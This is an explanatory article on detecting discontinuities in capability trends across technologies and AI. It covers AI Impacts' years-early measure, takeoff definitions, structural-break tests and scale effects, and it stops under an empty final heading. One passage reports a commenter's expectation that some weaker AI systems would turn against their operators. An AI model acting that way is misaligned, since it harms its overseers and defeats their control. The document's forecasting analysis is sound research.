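# Detecting discontinuities in long-run capability trends across species and technologies

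## What counts as a break in a capability trend?

A capability trend is a record of how well animals, people or machines have done something over a long period, such as the speed of the fastest vehicle, the height of the tallest building, or the share of exam questions that the best AI system answers correctly. Many trends climb steadily for decades or centuries, while others seem to jump or to change pace around some date. Economic historians argue over whether the Industrial Revolution was such a break, and researchers who study human evolution argue similarly about language and stone tools. AI forecasters likewise disagree over whether machines will reach and pass human ability gradually or all at once. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases of abrupt technological progress as a baseline for what to expect from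 AI.

People use "break" to mean several different things, and the same data can contain a break in one sense but not in another.

### Metrics and records

A capability metric is a number that measures how well a species, technology or AI system does something, and almost any activity can be measured in several ways. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the example of ginning cotton, which means removing the seeds from the fibre. One could track the cotton that a gin cleans per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount that a worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or the number of injuries to workers. A new machine can greatly change one of these and barely affect another. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, made sending short messages vastly faster, but Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous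 progress in history* that a ship was still quicker for anything over about 1,400 words.

Anyone with enough ingenuity can find a metric that shows a break. AI Impacts' researchers therefore exclude metrics built to contain a break and metrics that hardly anyone cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

For long histories, AI Impacts uses a frontier series, which records the best value of the metric reached by each date. A ship slower than the current record doesn't change the series, so the series can stay flat but cannot fall. Since the sources for old records are patchy, the researchers enter the best value they are confident of. If a record in 1909 was between 10 and 12, they enter 10. If an improvement came sometime between 2010 and 2015, they enter it at 2015. Entering 10 when the true value was 12 makes the next record look like a bigger step than it was, so the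 researchers may note the higher figure where it would matter.

### The shape of ordinary growth

Judging whether a new record is surprising requires some idea of how the old trend would have continued, which depends on its shape. A linear trend adds the same amount every year, while an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor. The two can be hard to distinguish at first. Starting from 100, a linear trend that adds 2 a year reaches 104 after two years, and an exponential trend that grows 2% a year reaches 104.04. After 200 years, the linear trend reaches 500 and the exponential one about 5,200.

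In a hyperbolic trend, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, a metric that follows the formula 20,000 ÷ (200 − *t*), where *t* is years since the start, begins at 100 and takes 100 years to reach 200, another 50 to reach 400, and another 25 to reach 800. The formula approaches infinity as *t* approaches 200, a date called the asymptote. No real quantity can reach infinity, so any real trend of this shape must depart from the curve before then.

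Graphs of long trends often have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on such an axis, and the slope of the line shows the growth rate. Linear growth flattens out, while hyperbolic growth curves upward. On an ordinary axis, steady growth of 2% a year over a thousand years looks almost flat for centuries and then rises steeply. A reader can easily mistake the start of the steep rise for a turning point, although the growth rate never changed.

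### Jumps, kinks and smooth acceleration

Here are three invented metrics, each of which starts at 100 and gains 2 units in its first year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 148 | 150 | 152 |
| Kink | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 122 | 130 |
| Smooth acceleration | 100 | 102 | 105 | 109 | 114 | 120 | 127 |

A jump is a sudden rise in the level of a metric. In the example, the metric gains 42 units in year 4 and then returns to gaining 2 a year, though after a real jump the old pace may not resume. A kink is a sudden change of pace without a sudden change of level. In the example, the metric gains 2 units a year at first and 8 a year from year 3. When statisticians fit a trend to such data, they include a breakpoint, a date at which the slope or the level can change. The slope ratio is the pace after the breakpoint divided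 by the pace before it, which is 4 for this kink. In smooth acceleration the pace also rises, from 2 units a year to 7, but each year's gain is only one unit larger than the last, so no single year marks the change. By year 6 the kinked metric and the smoothly accelerating one are only 3 units apart. With a few noisy measurements, telling them apart takes statistical tests and sometimes more data than are available.

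A trend can have a very large kink without a large jump. When AI Impacts' researchers treated the land speed record as a single linear trend, they found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, but the record's growth rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. Jumps and kinks can also occur together. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was far taller than any earlier known structure, and within about a century the Egyptians had built four successively taller pyramids. Grace considers the change in growth rate more basic than the jump, and Djoser the start of that change.

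"Discontinuity" most often means a jump. AI Impacts defines it as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolating the earlier trend. Some writers also use the word for kinks, as in a "discontinuity in the rate", and much of the disagreement about AI involves people using the word in different senses.

### Histories and snapshots

Jumps and kinks occur in the history of one thing, such as a lineage of animals, a technology, or the record for some feat. Comparing many species or machines at one moment cannot by itself reveal them. Suppose that four living species score 10, 12, 13 and 40 on a test of problem-solving. The gap between 13 and 40 is real, but it is not a break in a trend, because all four scores have the same date. The top scorer's ancestors may have risen in a single leap or through a long series of intermediate forms that are now extinct. Living species did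 not descend from one another, so ranking them by score does not reconstruct the path that any of them took. The gap between apes and humans, from which some writers infer that AI could jump, is also a comparison at one moment. Evidence from fossils and archaeology is needed to show how quickly that gap arose.

A frontier series tracks only the best performance at each date, so when the record passes from one technology to another, the series can leave out the new technology's earlier progress. In Grace's account of Atlantic crossings, passenger liners had been getting a little faster for about eighty years before 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. With enough range it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, but it had nowhere near enough. Aeroplanes kept improving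 in both speed and range, and the first to cross without stopping, in 1919, flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Sixteen years of improvement in aircraft entered the Atlantic record on one day. The jump in crossing speed was real, but it need not reflect a sudden improvement in aircraft.

### Counting a jump in years

To compare jumps in bridges, telegraphs and explosives, researchers need a common unit. AI Impacts uses years. The years-early size of a jump is the number of years of progress that it contains, at the earlier rate, minus the number of years that actually passed:

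years-early size = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

AI Impacts illustrates the calculation with a metric that was at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at 2 units a year. Only five years have passed, so the development is a 95-year discontinuity.

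Most of the judgement goes into estimating the "earlier yearly gain". The researchers assess a data point only if it has at least two predecessors, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with, and they leave out points where they suspect earlier records are missing. They then choose the stretch of history that counts as the current trend. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, they may compare a record from 1992 with only the years since 1967. They assume the trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and lean towards exponential in doubtful cases. They calculate the rate as the average between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, without fitting a line through all of them. They don't revise the trend after a single leap, but after two in a row they accept that the metric has entered a faster period and start a new trend.

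The size of the discontinuity depends on the assumed shape of the trend, even in the simple example. A gain of 2 units a year on a level of 600 is growth of one third of one percent. At that rate of exponential growth, the metric would have needed about 86 years to get from 600 to 800, since ln(800/600) ÷ ln(602/600) ≈ 86. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of about 81 years, compared with 95 for a linear trend. A hyperbola with the same level and slope at the last data point would reach 800 in 75 years, which gives a discontinuity of 70 years. This hyperbola goes to infinity after 300 years, so a development in year five could be at most 295 years early.

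The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts has no full series for the largest ships, so it uses the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Measured against an exponential trend in warship size, the Great Eastern came around 400 years early. But warship growth had been closer to hyperbolic, and against a hyperbolic trend the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size. That hyperbola rises to infinity little more than a decade after the Great Eastern, so even a far larger ship could not have been much earlier.

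AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it contains between 10 and 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it contains at least 100. "Substantial" covers both. These cut-offs are conventions, and a discontinuity that contains more years of progress is not necessarily more important. If a metric has barely moved for millennia, a modest improvement can equal centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

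Catching up after a period of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity. Suppose the metric in the example had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen to 800 overnight. The gain would still represent 100 years of progress, but 100 years would have passed, so the discontinuity would be zero, even though a graph would show a vertical jump. This rule makes sense if the aim is to find progress that came ahead of the trend, but it excludes some events that people at the time would have experienced as sudden changes.

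When the earlier data are sparse or erratic, the best-guess line is unreliable, so a new point far from it is not very surprising. The last step is therefore to judge whether each discontinuity clearly departs from an established trend. AI Impacts calls those that do "robust". Of the 88 substantial discontinuities its researchers found, they judged only 20 robust.

### Takeoff speed and surprise

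Writers on AI often put the question in terms of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. Slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. This classification doesn't specify when a takeoff starts or ends. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines the start as the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022.

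In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that doesn't require choosing start and end points. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise, it is fast. The same rule applies to an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and to longer intervals in the same ratio. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied the test to historical estimates of world output and found only two periods that would qualify as fast. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The other period, from 10,000 to 4000 BC, includes the beginnings of farming and is less certain because the records are thin.

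Christiano's test differs from the years-early measure in two ways. First, it applies to the output of the whole economy, so an AI system could leap ahead on every technical metric without affecting the result until businesses used it. Second, it measures how sharply growth accelerates by comparing the lengths of two doublings, rather than extrapolating an earlier trend. A hyperbola like the one above, on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, counts as slow however steep it becomes, because a four-year doubling and a two-year doubling both come before the first one-year doubling.

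A third approach compares progress with forecasts that people made beforehand. This is closer to what many people mean by a surprise, and it can classify a development differently from extrapolation in either direction. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1957, was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Yet Grace argues that an attentive observer could have predicted the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and an unpowered projectile has to go very fast to travel that far, so the first rocket to cross the ocean was bound to be much faster than any aeroplane. In 1986, by contrast, a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at about 30 kelvin astonished physicists, although that temperature was not radically above the trend. The accepted theory had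 seemed to rule out anything much warmer, and nobody expected a ceramic to behave this way.

Forecasts can draw on everything people know, including facts that no single data series contains. But for most of history nobody wrote forecasts down, and later claims about what an observer could have foreseen may be biased by hindsight. Extrapolation is therefore the only method that works as well for pyramids as for computers.

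### Fast progress without a break

Speed and continuity are separate properties, and CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists them separately. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and economic growth, one participant observes that income per person grew by roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, and that ten years of growth at 20% would equal about 90 years of progress at that rate. Income would not have to jump at any point in those ten years. If the growth rate switched from 2% to 20% overnight, the income trend would have a kink, but if the rate rose gradually, the trend would only accelerate smoothly.

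The years-early measure is awkward to use when a trend's growth rate rises, because the result depends on how often the data were recorded. If growth rises from 2% to 20% a year, each year at the new rate brings about nine years of progress at the old one. In yearly data, each point is therefore about eight years early, which is below the ten-year threshold. With one data point per decade, the same growth appears as a single discontinuity of a little over 80 years. Ancient and prehistoric series often have gaps of centuries between points, so some of their jumps may be kinks or curves that nobody recorded in enough detail.

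Christiano's test has the opposite weakness, as arithmetic in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* helps to show. Suppose that AI can do everything people do, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, world output first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced about one eightieth of what people did, so the total rose from just over 1 to 2 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, though few people living through it would call it slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. No four-year doubling has come before it, so takeoff is fast. In both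 cases AI output grows exponentially, with no jump or kink.

Forecasters care whether progress is continuous or jumps because this affects how much warning people get. When progress is continuous, weaker systems come before stronger ones, and people can study their failures. A commenter on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* expects that some AI systems, especially weaker ones, would turn against their operators early, while there was still time to react. A jump would skip those systems. But continuous progress can also be fast, so the weaker systems may not stay current for long. AI output that tripled every year would go from a tenth of human output to all of it in about two years.

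## How can a real change of pace be told from noise?

A kink becomes visible only gradually, as new values move away from the old line, and scatter in the measurements can hide a kink or look like one. Most of the methods below come from economists, who have worked on this problem for decades because they want to know whether the trend in growth, inflation or productivity has changed.

### A line that can bend

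The simplest model of a trend with a kink is

y = a + bt + d · max(0, t − τ) + error

Here y is the metric at time t, a is its level at the start, and b is the yearly gain before the breakpoint τ (tau). The term max(0, t − τ) is zero until the breakpoint and then grows by one each year, so d is the extra yearly gain. The pace after the break is b + d, and the slope ratio is (b + d) ÷ b. The error is the difference between y and the line, from sources such as measurement noise, luck and real influences that the model leaves out. The kinked series in the first section has a = 100, b = 2, d = 6, τ = 3 and no error.

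The two straight pieces meet at τ, so this model cannot represent a jump. To allow one, an analyst adds a term that raises the level by a fixed amount from τ onwards.

For any given τ, the analyst picks the values of a, b and d that make the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the line as small as possible. A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. What matters is whether the improvement is larger than noise would usually produce. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. It uses the ratio

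F = [(S₀ − S₁) ÷ q] ÷ [S₁ ÷ (n − k)]

where S₀ is the sum of squared gaps for the straight line, S₁ is the sum for the line with a break, q is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, n is the number of data points, and k is the number of coefficients in the larger model. The top half measures the improvement per added coefficient, and the bottom half estimates the noise. Suppose that the seven values of the kinked series carried random errors with a typical size of 2. The bent line would then leave a sum of squares of about 16 and the straight line about 87. That gives an F of roughly 18, well above the 7.7 that noise exceeds only 5% of the time in so small a sample.

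The test's 5% false-positive rate holds only if the analyst chose the date of the suspected change before looking at the data. An analyst who picks 1974 because output visibly slowed after that year's oil shock has already used the data.

### Searching for the date

Analysts usually don't know the date of a possible break in advance. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) recounts that Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to compute the test at every possible date and keep the largest result. Econometricians call this the sup-F test, from "supremum". Testing many dates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a high value. If an analyst tested ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. The real calculation is harder because neighbouring dates share most of their data, and Donald Andrews gave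 a general solution only in 1993.

The corrected tables in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, show how much searching for the date of a change raises the threshold for significance. When one coefficient may change at a single fixed date, the test statistic must exceed 3.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold rises to 8.68 when the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series, and to 9.71 for the middle 90%. Taking square roots of the first two thresholds converts them to standard errors, the typical size of the error in an estimate. The estimated change must be about 1.95 standard errors from zero if the date was fixed, and 2.95 if it came from searching the middle 70%. Analysts leave out the ends of the series because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope.

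These tables don't strictly apply to capability trends. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, points out that Andrews assumes strictly stationary explanatory variables, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. In a trend the explanatory variable is time itself, which only grows. Kurozumi (2014), in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors*, found that the right threshold depends on the form of the explanatory variables, and calculated new thresholds for a linear trend whose level and slope may both change. For a search over the middle 90% of the series, the 5% threshold is 13.70, compared with 12.80 in Andrews' table for two coefficients, so an analyst who used the older table would report somewhat too many breaks. Kurozumi's thresholds don't apply to the joined-up line above either, because its level cannot change separately. For that model the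 analyst can simulate thousands of straight trends with realistic noise, run the same search on each, and see how large the statistic gets when there is no kink.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to series with several breaks by choosing the set of dates that minimises the sum of squared gaps. There are nearly 3.8 million ways to place four breaks among 100 points, but the points form at most 5,050 segments. An algorithm that fits each segment once can quickly find the best combination. For some kinds of data, analysts can also find one break, hold it fixed and look for the next. Casini and Perron warn that this shortcut fails for breaks in a linear trend.

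Even when a break is real, its date may be uncertain. According to Casini and Perron, the usual confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small. An alternative method produces intervals that contain the true date more reliably, but they can span the entire series when errors persist from one observation to the next.

### Choosing among curves

A significant test against a straight line doesn't show that the trend has a kink, because a smoothly accelerating curve would also beat the straight line. Analysts therefore compare several shapes. One common yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which for ordinary least-squares fits is

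BIC = n · ln(S ÷ n) + k · ln(n)

The first term of BIC falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with the number of coefficients k. The model with the lowest total is preferred. A kink at an unknown date adds two coefficients, d and τ. To lower the total, the kink has to cut the sum of squared gaps by about 26% with 20 data points, and by about 9% with 100. BIC can rank curves of quite different shapes, but it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

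Another approach is to hide the later data, fit each curve to the earlier data and measure how badly it predicts the rest. The analyst then adds one more point to the earlier data and repeats the exercise. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used this method to compare eight curves, mainly by their errors over the following six months. Curves that follow the noise too closely predict badly, because noise does not repeat. But the method is of little use soon after a kink, because a bent line cannot predict better than a straight one until there are enough points from the new period to estimate the new slope.

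### How long one has to wait

The length of the wait depends on the standard error of the new slope, which anyone can calculate by hand. For independent errors,

standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

If an index is measured every quarter and has a scatter of 2 points around its trend, the slope estimated from the first year after a suspected break has a standard error of about 2.5 points a year. That year has five measurements, at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 year. The squares of their distances from the average date add up to 0.625, and the standard error is the scatter divided by the square root of that sum. After two years there are nine measurements, the sum is 3.75, and the standard error is about 1.0. After three years it is about 0.6.

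If the index had been gaining 10 points a year, one year of unchanged progress could easily produce a measured gain of anywhere from 5 to 15 points. The table shows how long an analyst would have to wait for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from that pace.

| New pace, points a year | Date known in advance | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 months | 1 year |
| 15 | 1½ years | 1¾ years |
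| 12 | 2¾ years | 3¼ years |

The last column uses Andrews' threshold of 2.95 standard errors as a rough guide. Both columns apply when the analyst knows the old pace and the scatter exactly from a long history. If the analyst had to estimate the scatter from the five new points alone, the threshold for a known date would rise from 1.96 standard errors to 3.18. With data like these, confirming that the pace has doubled takes about a year, a 50% increase closer to two, and a 20% increase three or more.

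Measuring more often helps less than measuring for longer. After one year of quarterly measurements, the standard error is 2.5. Measuring monthly instead would lower it to about 1.8, while a second year of quarterly measurements would lower it to 1.0.

An analyst who is willing to assume there was no jump can decide sooner whether the pace changed. In the joined-up model, the new line has to start where the old one ends, which reduces the standard error to about 1.5 after one year and about 0.6 after two. But if there was a jump, it will show up in this model as a change of pace. After a year, a one-off gain of 3 points at the breakpoint, with no change of pace, would look like an extra 4 points a year.

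### Short series, records and release dates

Capability data rarely meet the assumptions behind these numbers. The series are short, and the noise in a frontier series is lopsided because the series tracks only the best result so far. A lucky result raises the record and keeps it high until a better one beats it, while an unlucky result doesn't change it. After a lucky result, small real improvements don't show up, so the series stays flat for a while and then steps up.

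The record also depends on how many candidates people test. Suppose ten AI models are equally capable and luck typically moves each score by 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 3.1 points above the models' true level. With forty models, it will be about 4.3 points above. A burst of new entrants can therefore raise the record even if no model is better than before.

Developers choose when to release a model, so release dates are not a neutral sample of progress. If a company holds a model back for six months, half a year of improvement appears in the public record at once. If it starts to publish every small improvement, that period contributes more points and so counts more in the fit, which can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. To counter this, Epoch AI repeated its comparison on data interpolated linearly between successive records.

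Errors can also persist from one observation to the next. A test that happens to suit one family of models will overstate the capability of several releases in a row, so those releases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the standard error of a slope in a long series is about 1.7 times as large as the simple formula gives. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, report that Andrews' thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors varies, so they calculate thresholds from simulated data instead.

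Finally, several curves may fit the same data almost equally well. The parabola that best fits the kinked series from the first section comes within 1.7 points of all seven of its values. If the data scattered by 2 points, nobody could reliably tell whether the pace had changed in year 3 or had been rising all along. A straight trend can also look bent when the vertical scale is unevenly stretched or compressed.

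### Shocks that last

All the calculations so far assume that the metric scatters around a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue that technology costs behave differently. They compare two models for the logarithm of a cost, y:

trend plus noise: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In both, μ is the average yearly change, and eₜ and nₜ are random shocks. Suppose the cost comes in well below the line one year. The best guess for next year is back on the line under trend plus noise, but under the random walk it starts from the new, lower value. Because shocks accumulate in a random walk, the metric can stay off any straight line for years without a change in the underlying pace.

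Lasting shocks make kinks much harder to confirm. Suppose the quarterly index follows a random walk with shocks of typically 2 points each quarter. The best estimate of its pace is the total gain divided by the number of years. The standard error is 4 points a year after one year and still 2.8 after two. It takes 16 years to fall to 1.0, compared with two years when the noise is temporary variation around a trend. Whether shocks last can matter more than the choice of statistical test.

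Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies, including memory chips, solar panels, chemicals and household appliances. They placed themselves at each past date in turn, estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes, and predicted up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The random walk predicted better on average than trend plus noise, especially over short periods. In its basic form, with independent shocks, the model also says how wrong the forecasts should be:

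average squared error = K² · (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) · (h + h² ÷ m)

The expected squared forecast error is K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (h + h² ÷ m), where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past changes used, and h is the number of years ahead. The term h comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and h² ÷ m comes from error in the estimated drift. The fraction (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) corrects for having to estimate K. For a forecast ten years ahead from five past changes, the formula gives a typical error of 7.7 times K. Actual errors grew with h roughly as the model implies once Farmer and Lafond allowed for some correlation between successive shocks.

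The same model shows how often luck alone would produce a discontinuity by the years-early measure. In the data, primary aluminium became about 2% cheaper a year, with yearly shocks of about 8%, so one ordinary shock equals about four years of progress. A ten-year jump needs a favourable shock 2.5 times the usual size, and the probability of that is about 0.6% in any one year. Over the 40 years in the series, the chance of at least one is around one in five. For memory chips, the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.45 a year with shocks of 0.38, so an ordinary shock equals less than one year of progress and a ten-year jump by luck is practically impossible. Fast-improving technologies had larger shocks in absolute terms, but slow ones tended to have larger shocks relative to their pace. A ten-year discontinuity is therefore weaker evidence of something unusual in a slow series than in a fast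 one.

Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish lasting shocks from broken trends among three major advances in the field. Such tests could help show which model applies, but they need long series, and many of Farmer and Lafond's had only 15 or 20 points, which they consider much too short. The random walk model also does not rule out breaks. Farmer and Lafond see several clear changes of trend in their data, though these are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their results apply only loosely to record series, because their data are costs, which can go up as well as down.

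### An experiment in early detection

Researchers can check a detection method by running it on simulated data in which they know whether the pace changed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, into one capability score per model. They tested it on simulated histories in which model capability rises in a straight line until a certain date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises two, four or eight times as fast. One set-up has 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with each model taking a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities from the simulated benchmark results alone, then fitted a line with one breakpoint, mainly to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the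 slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it passed a set threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Larger accelerations changed the detection time little. Noise had the largest effect, and detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. These figures are best treated as approximate because the paper's appendix lists somewhat different settings from its main text.

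Two to three months is far shorter than the year in the hand calculation, partly because the simulated data are plentiful, with some 60 models a year, and have independent errors. The other reason is that the criterion is a slope ratio above 2, not a statistically significant change. The slope after a recent breakpoint is very uncertain and can easily come out steep by chance. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

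With a false-alarm rate that high, an alarm is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Suppose that a real acceleration occurs in 10 out of 100 periods and that the method catches all of them. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations to examine more closely, call it "fairly *ad hoc*", and suggest borrowing from sequential testing. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks as new data arrive. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, much as each additional date in a search does, and the classical tests for breaks assume a single check of a finished series.

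On real data, the procedure placed a breakpoint in April 2024 and estimated that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just under the threshold of 2. Given the false-alarm rate, that result needs support from other evidence.

### Hindsight and foresight

Fitting a breakpoint takes data from both sides of the break, but people living at the time had only the data from before it. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, written during AI Impacts' work on discontinuities, Korzekwa (2020) separates the question of how progress happened from the question of how well a forecaster would have done by extrapolating at the time, which analysts tend to merge.

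The size of a discontinuity can look very different in hindsight than it did at the time. When the first aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic, the improvement in steamship crossing times could have been either linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster at the time would probably have assumed an exponential trend and been wrong by a much shorter period.

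Forecasters also lacked information that historians now have. Builders in one part of the world may not have known the record for the tallest building or longest bridge in another, and some programmes were secret. Korzekwa thinks it's plausible that in 1945 nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear weapons projects. At other times, people knew more than the trend line showed. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked extremely badly, and the second was nearly as big an improvement on it as the first had been on sending letters by ship. But the second cable performed about as well as other good cables of its day. A sensible forecaster would have focused less on the points on a graph than on when someone would pay for another attempt and get a normal cable working.

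AI Impacts chose to focus on description. Korzekwa argues that descriptions are easier to reuse, check and compare across technologies, while simulating a forecaster means guessing what an imaginary person would have known and believed. He concedes that good answers about past forecasts might be more valuable to people trying to predict the future.

The two questions differ greatly for kinks, because everyone who lives through one faces the wait calculated above. A forecaster at the breakpoint has no data from the new period, and for months afterwards has too little to tell a faster pace from luck. Ho and colleagues illustrate this by extrapolating AI capability from the start of September 2024, which would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately picked the least favourable date, because they already knew that a new type of model was about to appear.

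## Can the choice of measuring scale create or hide a break?

The methods for finding a break all assume that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress. This is a natural assumption for height in metres but less obviously right for exam scores. If it is wrong, the graph can show a break where progress was steady or hide one that really happened.

### Three kinds of scale

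Ranking three pans from coolest to hottest by touch produces an ordinal scale, which shows their order but not how far apart their temperatures are. A Celsius thermometer provides an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is as big as a rise from 30 to 40 °C, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it begins at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. In kelvins, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

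An ordinal scale is enough to show that a new record beats the old one. Comparing the pace of progress in two periods requires an interval scale, and calculating percentage growth requires a ratio scale. For example, a rise from 10 to 11 °C is 10% in Celsius, 3.6% in Fahrenheit and 0.35% in kelvins.

In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) shows that treating ranks as distances can make progress seem explosive when it isn't. If a company releases one much better AI model, the top rank rises by one. If it reaches the same level through a hundred small releases, the top rank rises by a hundred.

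A measurement can be on a ratio scale even if the thing people care about is not. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has 50% more marks than someone who gets 4, but is not 50% better at maths. Brain volume is also on a ratio scale, but intelligence need not grow in proportion to it. Even physical metrics can have several reasonable scales. On a 3,000-mile crossing, raising a ship's average speed from 10 to 20 miles per hour saves 150 hours, but raising it from 20 to 30 saves only 50, so steady progress in speed is slowing progress when measured in travel time.

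### What a change of scale preserves

Let x be a metric on one scale and y = f(x) the same metric on another. Suppose f is smooth and strictly increasing, so its curve has no gaps or corners and a higher x always gives a higher y. The curve's slope at x is f′(x).

If f is continuous and strictly increasing, changing the scale from x to y = f(x) cannot create or remove a jump. When x jumps from x₁ to x₂, y jumps from f(x₁) to f(x₂). The size of the jump in y depends on f.

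For a kink, the chain rule of calculus gives the pace on the new scale:

pace of y = f′(x) × pace of x

If the level doesn't jump, x has the same value just before and just after the breakpoint, and so does f′(x). With an earlier pace of b and a later pace of b + d, the new slope ratio is

[f′(x) × (b + d)] ÷ [f′(x) × b] = (b + d) ÷ b

The steepness cancels, and the slope ratio is the same on both scales.

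Smooth acceleration has no such protection. Applying the chain rule again gives

acceleration of y = f′(x) × acceleration of x + f″(x) × (pace of x)²

where f″(x) is the rate at which the steepness of f changes. Even if x rises at a perfectly steady pace, the last term bends the trend in y. A curved scale can also straighten a bent trend, as a logarithm does with exponential growth. In fact, some rescaling will straighten any trend that rises smoothly without pausing, because one can simply label each level with the date on which the trend reached it. Someone who knows only the order of the levels therefore cannot say whether a single trend accelerated gradually.

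The table applies two rescalings to the three invented series from the first section.

| | Original | Logarithm | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump: years-early size | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Kink: slope ratio at the breakpoint | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Kink: average pace in the three years after ÷ three years before | 4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Smooth acceleration: last year's gain ÷ first year's gain | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

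AI Impacts' researchers are in effect choosing between the first two columns when they choose between a linear and an exponential trend. The third row matters when fitting a line to real data, because the slope ratio is independent of the scale only at the breakpoint itself. A fitted slope averages over years in which x moves to steeper or flatter parts of f, so the longer the stretches on either side, the more the estimated ratio depends on the scale.

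The guarantee also assumes that there are enough measurements to show the curve in detail. If there are only a few, a smooth scale that steepens sharply over a narrow range will make a continuous trend look like it has a break.

### Scores that need every step right

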